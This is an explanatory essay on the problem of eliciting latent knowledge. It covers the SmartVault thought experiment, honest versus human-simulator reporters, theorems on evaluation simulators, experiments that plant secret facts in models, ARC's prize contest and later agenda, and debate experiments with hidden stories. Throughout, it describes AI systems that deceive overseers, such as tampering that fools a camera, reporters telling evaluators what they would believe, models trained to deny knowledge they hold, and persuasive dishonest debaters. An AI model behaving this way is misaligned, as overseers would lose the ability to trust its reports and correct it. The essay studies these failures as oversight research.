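# Do experiments that give AI models private facts test the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

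## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the experiments that hide facts from the overseer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about the world, even when no human can tell whether the report is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on aligning powerful AI systems with human intentions. A fact is latent if the people asking about it cannot observe it, whether or not the model can.

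The problem matters for oversight, which means supervising AI systems and correcting them. Developers often train a model by grading its answers, so they need graders who can tell right answers from wrong ones. When a model knows more about a subject than its graders do, the graders reward answers that look right to them, and these may not be the answers the model would give if it reported what it knew.

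Researchers can't score an experiment on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) when nobody knows the true answer. A common workaround is to give a model a fact, hide it from the overseer (the person or weaker model who judges the answers), and see whether the overseer can still find out the truth. Whether such experiments test ELK, or only an easier problem that resembles it, depends on the details of the original problem.

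### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use the running example of the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what footage the camera will record afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the developers train a second model to imitate those judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences for ones whose predicted footage the second model scores highly.

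This can work without anyone understanding the actions, which makes it appealing but also lets it go wrong. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. The footage looks the same in each case and gets the same score. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. Training then pushes the system towards helping thieves do this, because the trainers only rewarded a picture of a safe diamond.

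More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because they dislike a world in which people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Their remedy uses the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a complicated break-in, its calculations must account for the tampering somewhere, since the tampering is why the camera will show one. In that sense the predictor knows about the tampering, and the owner would be safe if there were a way to ask it.

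### Two reporters that agree on every easy question

To question the predictor, the developers add a second output, called the reporter, which answers in ordinary language. The reporter shares all the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is going on. Training it requires questions with trustworthy answers, so the obvious place to start is simple situations. The developers have a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. They then ask the reporter "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reward correct answers. They hope it will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for anyone to follow.

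Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish. For concreteness, they suppose that the predictor and the human both make inferences with Bayes nets, networks in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. The two nets can contain different variables. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

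The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that spot, and answers with that option. The human simulator uses only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage, not the predictor's representation of the room. It computes what a human who saw the footage and actions would believe, and answers with that.

The two reporters give the same answer when the diamond is plainly there or plainly gone, and differ only where a person would be fooled. If the camera shows a diamond but the predictor's variables place it in a robber's pack, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The training set contains no such situations, because people could not have labelled them correctly. Both reporters therefore achieve the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and nothing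 in the data favours the honest one. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while the direct translator's correct answers increase its loss.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs that show which variables affect which others and what an agent can see when it makes a decision. They define an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and as honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. Training feedback cannot depend directly on anything latent for the developers, so an evaluator can do no better than reward answers that match its own best guess. They call an agent that always gives this best guess an evaluation simulator, a term that broadens "human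 simulator" to include evaluators that are not people.

They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that maximises its training reward under all shifts in conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. They give the example of a model that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Flawless labels from a human engineer fit both the rule "predict whether the code is correct" and the rule "predict what the engineer would say". The two rules give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

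The theorem shows that flawless training may produce the simulator, but it gives no probability that this will happen. It covers only strategies that select agents by their behaviour, so it does not apply to a method that inspects the model's internal workings or favours one reporter for a reason other than its behaviour.

### What counts as a clear failure

It would be easy to make ELK look impossible by choosing obscure enough questions. Christiano and colleagues guard against this. They work by a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it, and the breaker wins only by showing that three conditions hold:

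- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually the question then concerns something concrete that people easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation is a central case of tampering, not a borderline one.
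- The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not occur.

These conditions define the "narrow" version of ELK, which is the only version the authors address. They illustrate its limits with an example in which tiny machines have got into Bob's brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines make him say "7". A reporter that attributes the reply to randomness has not failed, because a human would have had no better explanation anyway. Alice then asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts. A reporter that explains this answer by Bob's schooling has failed, because people do have a model of why someone gives that answer, and the model no longer applies.

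Narrow ELK also does not require the reporter to explain how anything happened. The owner would ordinarily assume that the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is on the pedestal, and the reporter has to tell the owner when that explanation is false. Beyond that, Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributed what happened to chance or said it was something the owner could not understand. They think that answers this limited might be enough to deploy AI safely. Their reasoning, which they present as a sketch, is that people could use these answers to keep themselves safe from day to day and leave harder questions about the long term to their better-informed future selves.

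### Experiments with a built-in knowledge gap

Here, a knowledge gap is a difference, built into an experiment, between what the model knows and what its overseer knows. The experimenters know the fact, so they can score both the overseer's conclusion and the model's statements. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) explain that they plant facts in models to create a controlled setting in which they know the secret beforehand.

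Many oversight experiments follow a broader scheme called "sandwiching". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a non-expert who works with an AI system that can do the task but may not share human intentions, and an expert human who serves as the reference for judging both. The goal is for the non-expert to do the task reliably and have good grounds for confidence in the result. The SmartVault has no such expert, because no one can supply the reference answer when the predictor's plan is too complicated for any human to understand.

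Friedl and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can know more than its overseer, a difference in information and a difference in inference. Their example of a difference in information is Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. For a difference in inference, they imagine a drone that streams all its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The drone uses the laser data to judge the shapes and distances of objects, but the operator cannot interpret that data. An experiment that hides a fact creates a difference in information. This kind of difference is easier to create because researchers can withhold a document from anyone. A model that draws better conclusions than its overseer from the same evidence is harder to find, and its conclusions are harder to grade.

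Researchers put the hidden fact in one of two places. One is the model's context, the material it reads before it answers. The debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) are about a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also gives the debaters information that the judge lacks. The other place is the model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. Cywiński and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to tailor its replies to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. In both cases, the experimenters give the model a private fact, which they withhold from the overseer and which anyone would understand if told.

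Where the fact is stored affects what the model could offer as proof. A debater who has read the text can quote from it, but a model with a fact in its weights may have no sentence to quote. For example, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared nowhere in its training data or its prompt.

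### Three meanings of "knowledge it could never cite"

Doubts about experiments that use private facts tend to start from the thought that a powerful model will know things it could never cite. The phrase "could never cite" can mean at least three things, with different consequences for experiments.

It can mean that the answer cannot be put into words. Christiano and colleagues mention the question of whether an alien form of life has moral value, which might require concepts that people do not yet have. Even a fully willing model could not tell the questioner the answer, because no sentence in the questioner's language expresses it.

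In some cases, the model can state its answer in a word but cannot point to anything that would let the overseer confirm it. The drone's operator, who has all the laser readings but cannot interpret them, is in roughly this position. An owner who can see the vault only through a camera that someone has tampered with cannot confirm the answer either, because the owner lacks access to the evidence.

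Or it can mean that the internal representation has no human counterpart. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fundamental fields. They ask it whether this is the same chair that someone was sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have nothing in its model that stands for a chair as a single lasting object. It should still give the plain answer "yes", but to read that answer directly from the AI's internals, an outsider would need to know which patterns in the fields amount to a chair staying where it is.

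In the SmartVault example, the answer is simply "no". Christiano and colleagues call facts of this kind "pretty straightforward" and note that an evaluator who hears "no" can reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked. Although the truth is easy to state, the problem is hard because the owner cannot check the evidence and because the AI's representation may not match human concepts, a possibility they discuss as ontology mismatch.

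Narrow ELK is about facts that are just as easy to state as private facts, so private facts are not too easy to state to serve as a test. A better objection is that the model usually receives a private fact already expressed in human concepts, and often with evidence that a person could read and understand if the experimenters allowed it.

### Two views of what private facts test

Researchers have argued over parts of this question in separate places, and no one exchange seems to contain the whole of it.

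On the sceptical view, a private fact tests whether a model will honestly report something a person could have stated, which is not the hard part of ELK. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of its 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A model that reads an English text and answers English questions about it has comparatively little mapping to do. Debate researchers have made a related criticism of experiments that hide a text from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that this kind of gap between judge and debaters limits how fully an experiment can test debate's theoretical advantages. Superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and creativity as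 well as factual knowledge, so the gap should ideally combine several of these. Even Cywiński and colleagues grant that a single secret word is "a relatively simple form of hidden knowledge".

The definitions of the two reporters suggest a further argument for the sceptic. Experimenters who hold the answer key can catch a model that repeats what the overseer believes, because the overseer is sometimes wrong. But they would miss a human simulator that repeats what a person with the key would believe, because in this experiment that person is always right. That simulator would fail in the SmartVault as soon as a plan went beyond what any human could understand.

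The opposing view is that private facts isolate a real part of the problem and let researchers measure success. Some experimenters place their own work in this tradition. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), an experimental paper with the same main title as the original report, extends the ELK approach by looking for patterns in a model's activations (the values it computes internally as it processes text) that point robustly to the truth.

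Friedl and colleagues probably give the best support for this side, although they were not writing about private facts in particular. Their proofs assume that the developers and the agent recognise the same set of variables, which removes ontology mismatch, but the evaluation simulator remains a threat. Part of ELK is therefore the problem of which of two rules a model learns from its feedback, and that part arises even for facts that everyone involved could state. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on it, including studies of how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones and of "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault so they can test remedies) with hidden knowledge.

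These experiments also have a practical use, which is to expose techniques that don't work. If a technique cannot recover a planted word from a small model, there is little reason to trust it to recover stranger knowledge from a larger one, and only a planted word lets researchers identify such a failure with certainty. Success is much weaker evidence that the technique will work elsewhere, since it may depend on the fact having a simple and familiar form inside the model.

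The theorems do not apply to every experiment that hides a fact. In them, the danger comes from training a model on an evaluator's feedback and then asking it questions the evaluator would get wrong. An experiment may have a wide knowledge gap but never train a model on an ignorant overseer's feedback, or it may train the model on the correct answers. Neither design poses the choice between an honest reporter and a simulator of that overseer in the form that worried Christiano and his co-authors. Whether a particular experiment tests the problem therefore depends on where the model holds the knowledge, whether it is able to state it, whether anyone could check the statement, and whether the design could distinguish an honest report from a report of what a human would believe.

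## A human operator who knows more than the observer

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the original report by Christiano and colleagues, considers a knowledge gap between two people as a possible solution to the problem. Its simplest training strategy uses labels from a person who watches the footage, so a reporter that imitates this person makes no errors. If the labels came from someone who knew more than the watcher, a reporter that imitated the watcher would make errors, and training would penalize them.

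### How the operator produces better labels

A trusted human takes over the SmartVault's actuators and tries to fool a second human, who sees only the footage and the list of actions. The operator then answers the questions. If the operator hacked the camera and removed the diamond, the correct answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is "no", although the observer would have said "yes". The developers reward the reporter for matching the operator.

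The operator can know more than the observer without being cleverer or better educated. Christiano and colleagues assume that both have the same model of the world, and that the operator's advantage comes from having made the plan. In their example, the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. In reality, there are far more than a hundred ideas to consider. Similarly, a person who encrypts a message knows what it says, but an equally able person who sees only the encrypted text could take an impossibly long time to find out.

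A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer whenever the observer looks in the wrong places. The direct translator does better because it reads what happened from the predictor's representation. It still makes errors when the operator's trick makes that representation wrong too.

### The best inference a human could make

The observer missed the operator's plan but could follow it if the operator explained it. Another dishonest reporter could therefore simulate an observer who patiently checks all hundred vulnerabilities. When the simulated observer gets to number 9, the signs of tampering become clear, and the reporter answers "no", as the operator did. The reporter still bases its answer on the actions and the footage, and uses only human ideas about how the world works.

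No computer could check every possibility in a realistic case, so Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that makes the best inference it can. This reporter matches the direct translator in training if it detects every trick that the predictor detects. Suppose the operator exploits vulnerability 9 and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal. The predictor must then have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches human hypotheses as well as it can will identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator has no correct belief to translate, and both reporters are wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has subtleties, which they address when they discuss how much computation each reporter needs. If the argument holds, the operator's labels never favour the direct translator over the best-inference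 reporter.

The two reporters differ once the AI can use knowledge that no human has. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory. The attack happens under conditions that look innocuous to people and relies on physical principles they don't understand. The direct translator reports the tampering because the predictor represents it. The best-inference reporter misses it because the right hypothesis is not one a human could consider.

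Training a reporter on an operator's answers may not teach it that operators always know what they did. A human who carried out the transistor attack would most likely have stumbled on it by accident, so a reporter that predicts what an operator would say could simulate someone as surprised as the observer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 training cases. In 900, the observer can see what happened. In the other 100, the operator tampers with the camera without the observer noticing, and in 5 of those 100 the predictor also fails to detect the tampering. After deployment, the reporter is used on the same mix of cases plus 20 more, in which the AI's plan exploits physics that no human understands.

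| Reporter | Errors on 900 ordinary cases | Errors on 100 cases the operator understands and the observer does not | Training total | Errors on 20 cases only the AI understands | Deployment total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer imitator | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Best human inference | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The operator's labels distinguish the observer imitator, which makes 100 errors in training, from the other two reporters, which make 5 each. The labels can't distinguish those two from each other. Ten times as many operator cases would still leave them tied, at 50 errors each. They differ only on the last 20 cases, which no human can label.

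In deployment, the best-inference reporter makes 25 errors in 1,020 cases. But the SmartVault searches for plans that people will approve rather than picking plans at random, and a plan can win approval by fooling the reporter as easily as by protecting the diamond. The search could therefore select plans that fool the reporter far more often than they appear in the table.

### Using AI to improve human understanding

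When humans lack some piece of knowledge, AI systems could help them acquire it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the normal ways people improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. They imagine speeding this up with AI assistants trained using debate or related methods that break a task into pieces small enough for a human to judge. These methods might fail for many reasons, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. Christiano had already studied the obstacles to debate and similar proposals, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even if the methods work.

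The human operator can now exploit the transistor flaw deliberately and label the result correctly. A reporter that relies on the original human model gets these cases wrong, however well it reasons.

In the counterexample to this strategy, developers train the predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, while humans improve their model through changes they understand. There is no particular reason for the two processes to need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. The paper compares a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could plausibly take much more computation to train.

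A solution is meant to be competitive, which means it should need only slightly more computation than training the predictor without any safeguards. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to skip it. With so little extra computation, the assistants may teach people only part of what the predictor has learned. The dishonest reporter then makes the best inference it can from the best human understanding achievable within that limit. It passes every test that the humans and their assistants can devise, but it misses any tampering that relies on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

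What people can know is therefore partly limited by their resources. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a contest for solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), where it says it expects that humans could eventually understand the missing facts with enough time or AI help. The claim about the resources required is only a plausible conjecture. The original report leaves open whether groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can learn, which would defeat the counterexample.

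### Adopting the model that predicts best

Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal to use gradient descent to improve humans' model of the world directly. Developers search for the change in human beliefs that would give the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that humans consider improbable. A trained model estimates what a human with AI assistants would predict after adopting each change. An operator who adopts the result can label data using the best model of the world that the search can find within its budget, even if ordinary science would not have found it.

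Christiano and colleagues hope the search would add an account of transistors while leaving concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" intact. In the worst case, the best-predicting model lacks these concepts. It might also keep the words but change their meanings, which could be worse if nobody noticed. With this ontology mismatch, mentioned earlier, the operator could predict the footage very well and still not know how to use the model to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

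People might still be able to work out how the two sets of concepts relate. The authors compare the situation to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Discovering its rules from the inside might take humanity tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch the code run might need only a few years to recognise which parts correspond to familiar objects. The authors think this possibility is not sufficient. They want a procedure that would identify the correct correspondence for any model, because a careless search for a reporter that gives the right answers on labelled examples could find a human simulator again.

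They call this task ontology identification. It is the special case of ELK in which the predictor makes inferences in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. Their simplest illustration is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, though they don't expect the mismatch to take this form. Another possibility is an AI that predicts society through unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without considering what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's thinking match no concept that a person would recognise. They see signs of this in large language models, whose internals contain some structures that people recognise and many that they cannot interpret.

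### What success with a private fact leaves open

An experiment that hides a fact from an overseer resembles the operator strategy. The experimenters, who know the truth, are in the operator's position, and the overseer is in the observer's. Anyone could understand the private fact if told, so it lies inside the human model of the world.

The SmartVault's predictor knows more than the humans only because it infers more from footage and actions that they can also see. In an experiment where the overseer merely lacks information, the counterpart of the best-inference reporter is one that simulates a person who holds the answer key, and that reporter makes no errors.

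Success in such an experiment does not rule out the best-inference reporter, because the experiment contains no cases like the last 20 in the worked example. A longer story or a better-hidden word would not change this. To tell the two reporters apart, experimenters would need a fact that people could state but could not have inferred from the model's evidence, even with all the help they could get. They would also need another way to learn the answer.

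A simulation could provide an operator who knows more than the observer, since its designers can read the true state of the simulated world from the program. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that some contest entrants proposed training the reporter in simulations. ARC objected that it would be very hard to build a wide range of simulations realistic enough to train a competitive predictor. If the developers also trained on real-world data, the reporter might translate directly in the simulations and do something else outside them. These are serious objections to simulation as a solution, but they matter less for an experiment, which only has to show which kind of reporter a training method produced in one known setting.

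### What a worst-case argument can show

None of this means that training will usually produce a best-inference reporter. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy once they find a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. They say that even their simplest strategy might plausibly work, because a model may most naturally answer questions by translating the understanding it already has.

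They give two main reasons for holding strategies to such a strict standard. A method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They can also test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment would take, including strategies for models more capable than any that existed when they wrote. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

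Someone who expects ELK to be easy in practice can therefore accept every counterexample and still expect experiments with private facts to give useful evidence about real models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also describes a more cautious optimist, who expects ELK to become a problem eventually but hopes to rely until then on weaker AI systems, supervised through methods such as debate that break tasks into parts humans can understand. If humans can understand everything these systems know, the best-inference reporter gives the same answers as the direct translator, and the tie does no harm. Success with private facts is directly relevant to this plan. The plan's weakness is that people might not notice when a system's knowledge had gone beyond what they could understand.

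The stronger dishonest reporter might also be harmless. ARC describes it as a simulation of the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps them train the next, and so on. This reporter might be too slow or too complex for training to produce, or it might answer every question correctly. ARC thinks that showing this would require a new argument.

It is also unclear how much of ELK depends on ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They tentatively name learned optimization as another major difficulty, in which the predictor itself contains a process that searches or learns, such as one that builds new models of parts of the world while it runs. Questioning the predictor might then require solving ELK again for whatever that inner process has learned.

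If the figure is nearer 5%, an experiment that leaves out ontology mismatch omits only a small part of the problem, but it doesn't necessarily test the rest. A model that recalls a secret word may not involve learned optimization either. The authors are also sceptical of research that studies one of these difficulties by assuming the other is solved, because they think both approaches could miss important problems.

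### Attempts to break the tie

When two reporters make the same errors in training, selecting the honest one requires something other than the labels. ARC suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and in its contest rules it asked mainly for strategies that depend on the reporter's structure as well as its answers.

The original report describes several strategies of this kind. One penalises complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans think, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size and the predictor can grow, so translation may eventually become more complicated. Another strategy penalises computation, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising. The simulator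 could still use less computation if the training questions never required difficult inference, but they couldn't rule out a cleverly designed set of questions for which honest translation would use less.

The contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples that defeated the winning strategies. It found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

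In one proposal, the developers would train a reporter on the judgments of a series of evaluators, each more careful or better informed than the last, and hope that it generalises to the truth. ARC replies that it may instead generalise to the judgments of some later evaluator, who is better than any in the training data but could still miss some tampering. Labelling each judgment with the evaluator's place in the series doesn't fix this, because the reporter may learn how the developers produced the labels and then behave badly when asked about an evaluator too advanced for them to have used.

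Several prize-winners suggested starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, then training a series of more capable predictors and updating the reporter a little each time. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that small updates can keep a system honest if it is honest early in training. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a fundamentally new way of predicting, at first alongside the old one. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor could track individual cells or the moving patterns they form. The reporter would need a second translator for the new method, and a human simulator could be simpler to add. The reporter might then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

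Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that uses continuity. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a false picture of the room, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world barely differs between the last attempt in which the video shows the screen going up and the first in which it doesn't, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both. The human simulator switches from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe. The developers could penalise such jumps, but they would need to use the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the internal state but reverses the meaning, so honest answers would jump as well.

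### ARC's work since the contest

In late 2022, ARC turned to a different approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC still wanted to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. It now hoped to do this by understanding why a model normally makes a prediction and noticing when it makes the same prediction for a different reason. By 2024, when it published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the original report.

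ARC now works mainly on the more basic problem of estimating how a neural network will behave from its weights instead of from samples of its output. Michael Winer describes this agenda in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself and not the organisation. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

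ELK also remains hard to measure. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic lists it among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception that already have public benchmarks.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. *Returning to ARC* (2026) says that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation does not take many more resources than training the network to show the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. AI-assisted science failed for a similar reason in 2021, when he and his co-authors argued that gradient descent might acquire knowledge with fewer resources than people would need to understand it. ARC now hopes to use gradient descent to search for the explanations as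 well. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

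## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

While the Alignment Research Center worked mostly on theory, other researchers tested oversight on people and language models. In a common design, two debaters read a short story, and a judge who cannot see it answers a question about it. Julian Michael, who worked on one of the first of these experiments, explains why researchers use this design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Sandwiching experiments need an expert, a non-expert and a task that researchers can repeat many times, and such tasks are hard to find. Reading comprehension is a convenient substitute because anyone who has read the story counts as an expert on it.

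### Questions, quotes and protocols

Michael and colleagues ran debates between people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and Akbir Khan and colleagues ran debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both teams took science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. For each question, they gave the judge the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge helps little with invented stories. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' 2023 sessions, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

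Debate is a protocol in which two models or people argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 to train AI systems, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training a system to win debates would discourage it from making false claims that its opponent can refute.

In the baseline, called consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer before the judge, and that answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training a model on human ratings, in which a person has to assess an expert who may be misleading them and nobody else is there to object.

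In both protocols, experts can show the judge quotes from the story. The software marks quotes that match the story word for word, so the judge knows they are genuine. The judge doesn't see the surrounding text unless someone quotes that too.

Earlier experiments on QuALITY had a smaller knowledge gap between judges and debaters. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues let judges skim the story for 90 seconds and found that one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned as much from skimming as from the debaters' short arguments. They hid the story completely, let the judge ask questions, and let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted. They expected the wider gap to make judges depend more on the debaters, which would give debate a better chance of helping.

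### Human debaters

Nineteen people took part in the 2023 experiment, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. A consultant could write twice as much, so the judge received the same amount of material per round in both formats. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

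The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.42. Judges who exaggerate their confidence lower their expected score. Before the deduction for length, a judge who is 70% sure can expect about −0.88 by reporting 70% and about −1.10 by reporting 90%. The deduction gives the judge a reason to stop before the debaters have revealed the whole story piece by piece.

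Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so convincing the judge raised the score whether or not the answer was right.

One published debate concerns a spy story called *The Cool War*. The judge had to say why a Russian agent, Pashkov, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the buyers, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote was genuine, and after the opening statements the judge assigned the wrong answer a 70% probability.

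The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov plants in a stolen car an invoice taken from the Cubans, and another in which a captain reports finding it. The judge finally assigned 99% probability to the correct answer. On the same question, a judge who heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer failed to reach the right one. The researchers chose this transcript because it illustrates the difference between the protocols, so it may not be typical.

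Judges chose correctly in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two protocols worked equally well. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some of the questions were arguable. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by stopping at the start and assigning each answer a 50% probability.

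The team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time, which weakens the comparison. The difference was still barely statistically significant after the researchers accounted for which judge made each decision.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of cases, but GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 also wasted much of its space in debates, where 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotes.

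Michael and colleagues read the sessions with human experts in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence when it was needed, and in 33% the judge stopped too soon. These percentages are based on only about 25 failures for each protocol. The researchers expect more skilful experts to make consultancy worse and debate better, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilful too.

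### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues got better debates from language models a few months later. Their main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A model without access to the story then picked the version it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument, and consultants up to 300. The judges were language models or people, and 21 people judged the main test.

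| Experts and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge with no expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, GPT-4-Turbo judge (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Judges with no expert saw only the question and the two answers. People scored 60% this way, somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording of some questions probably revealed the answer. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging with no expert and reading the story.

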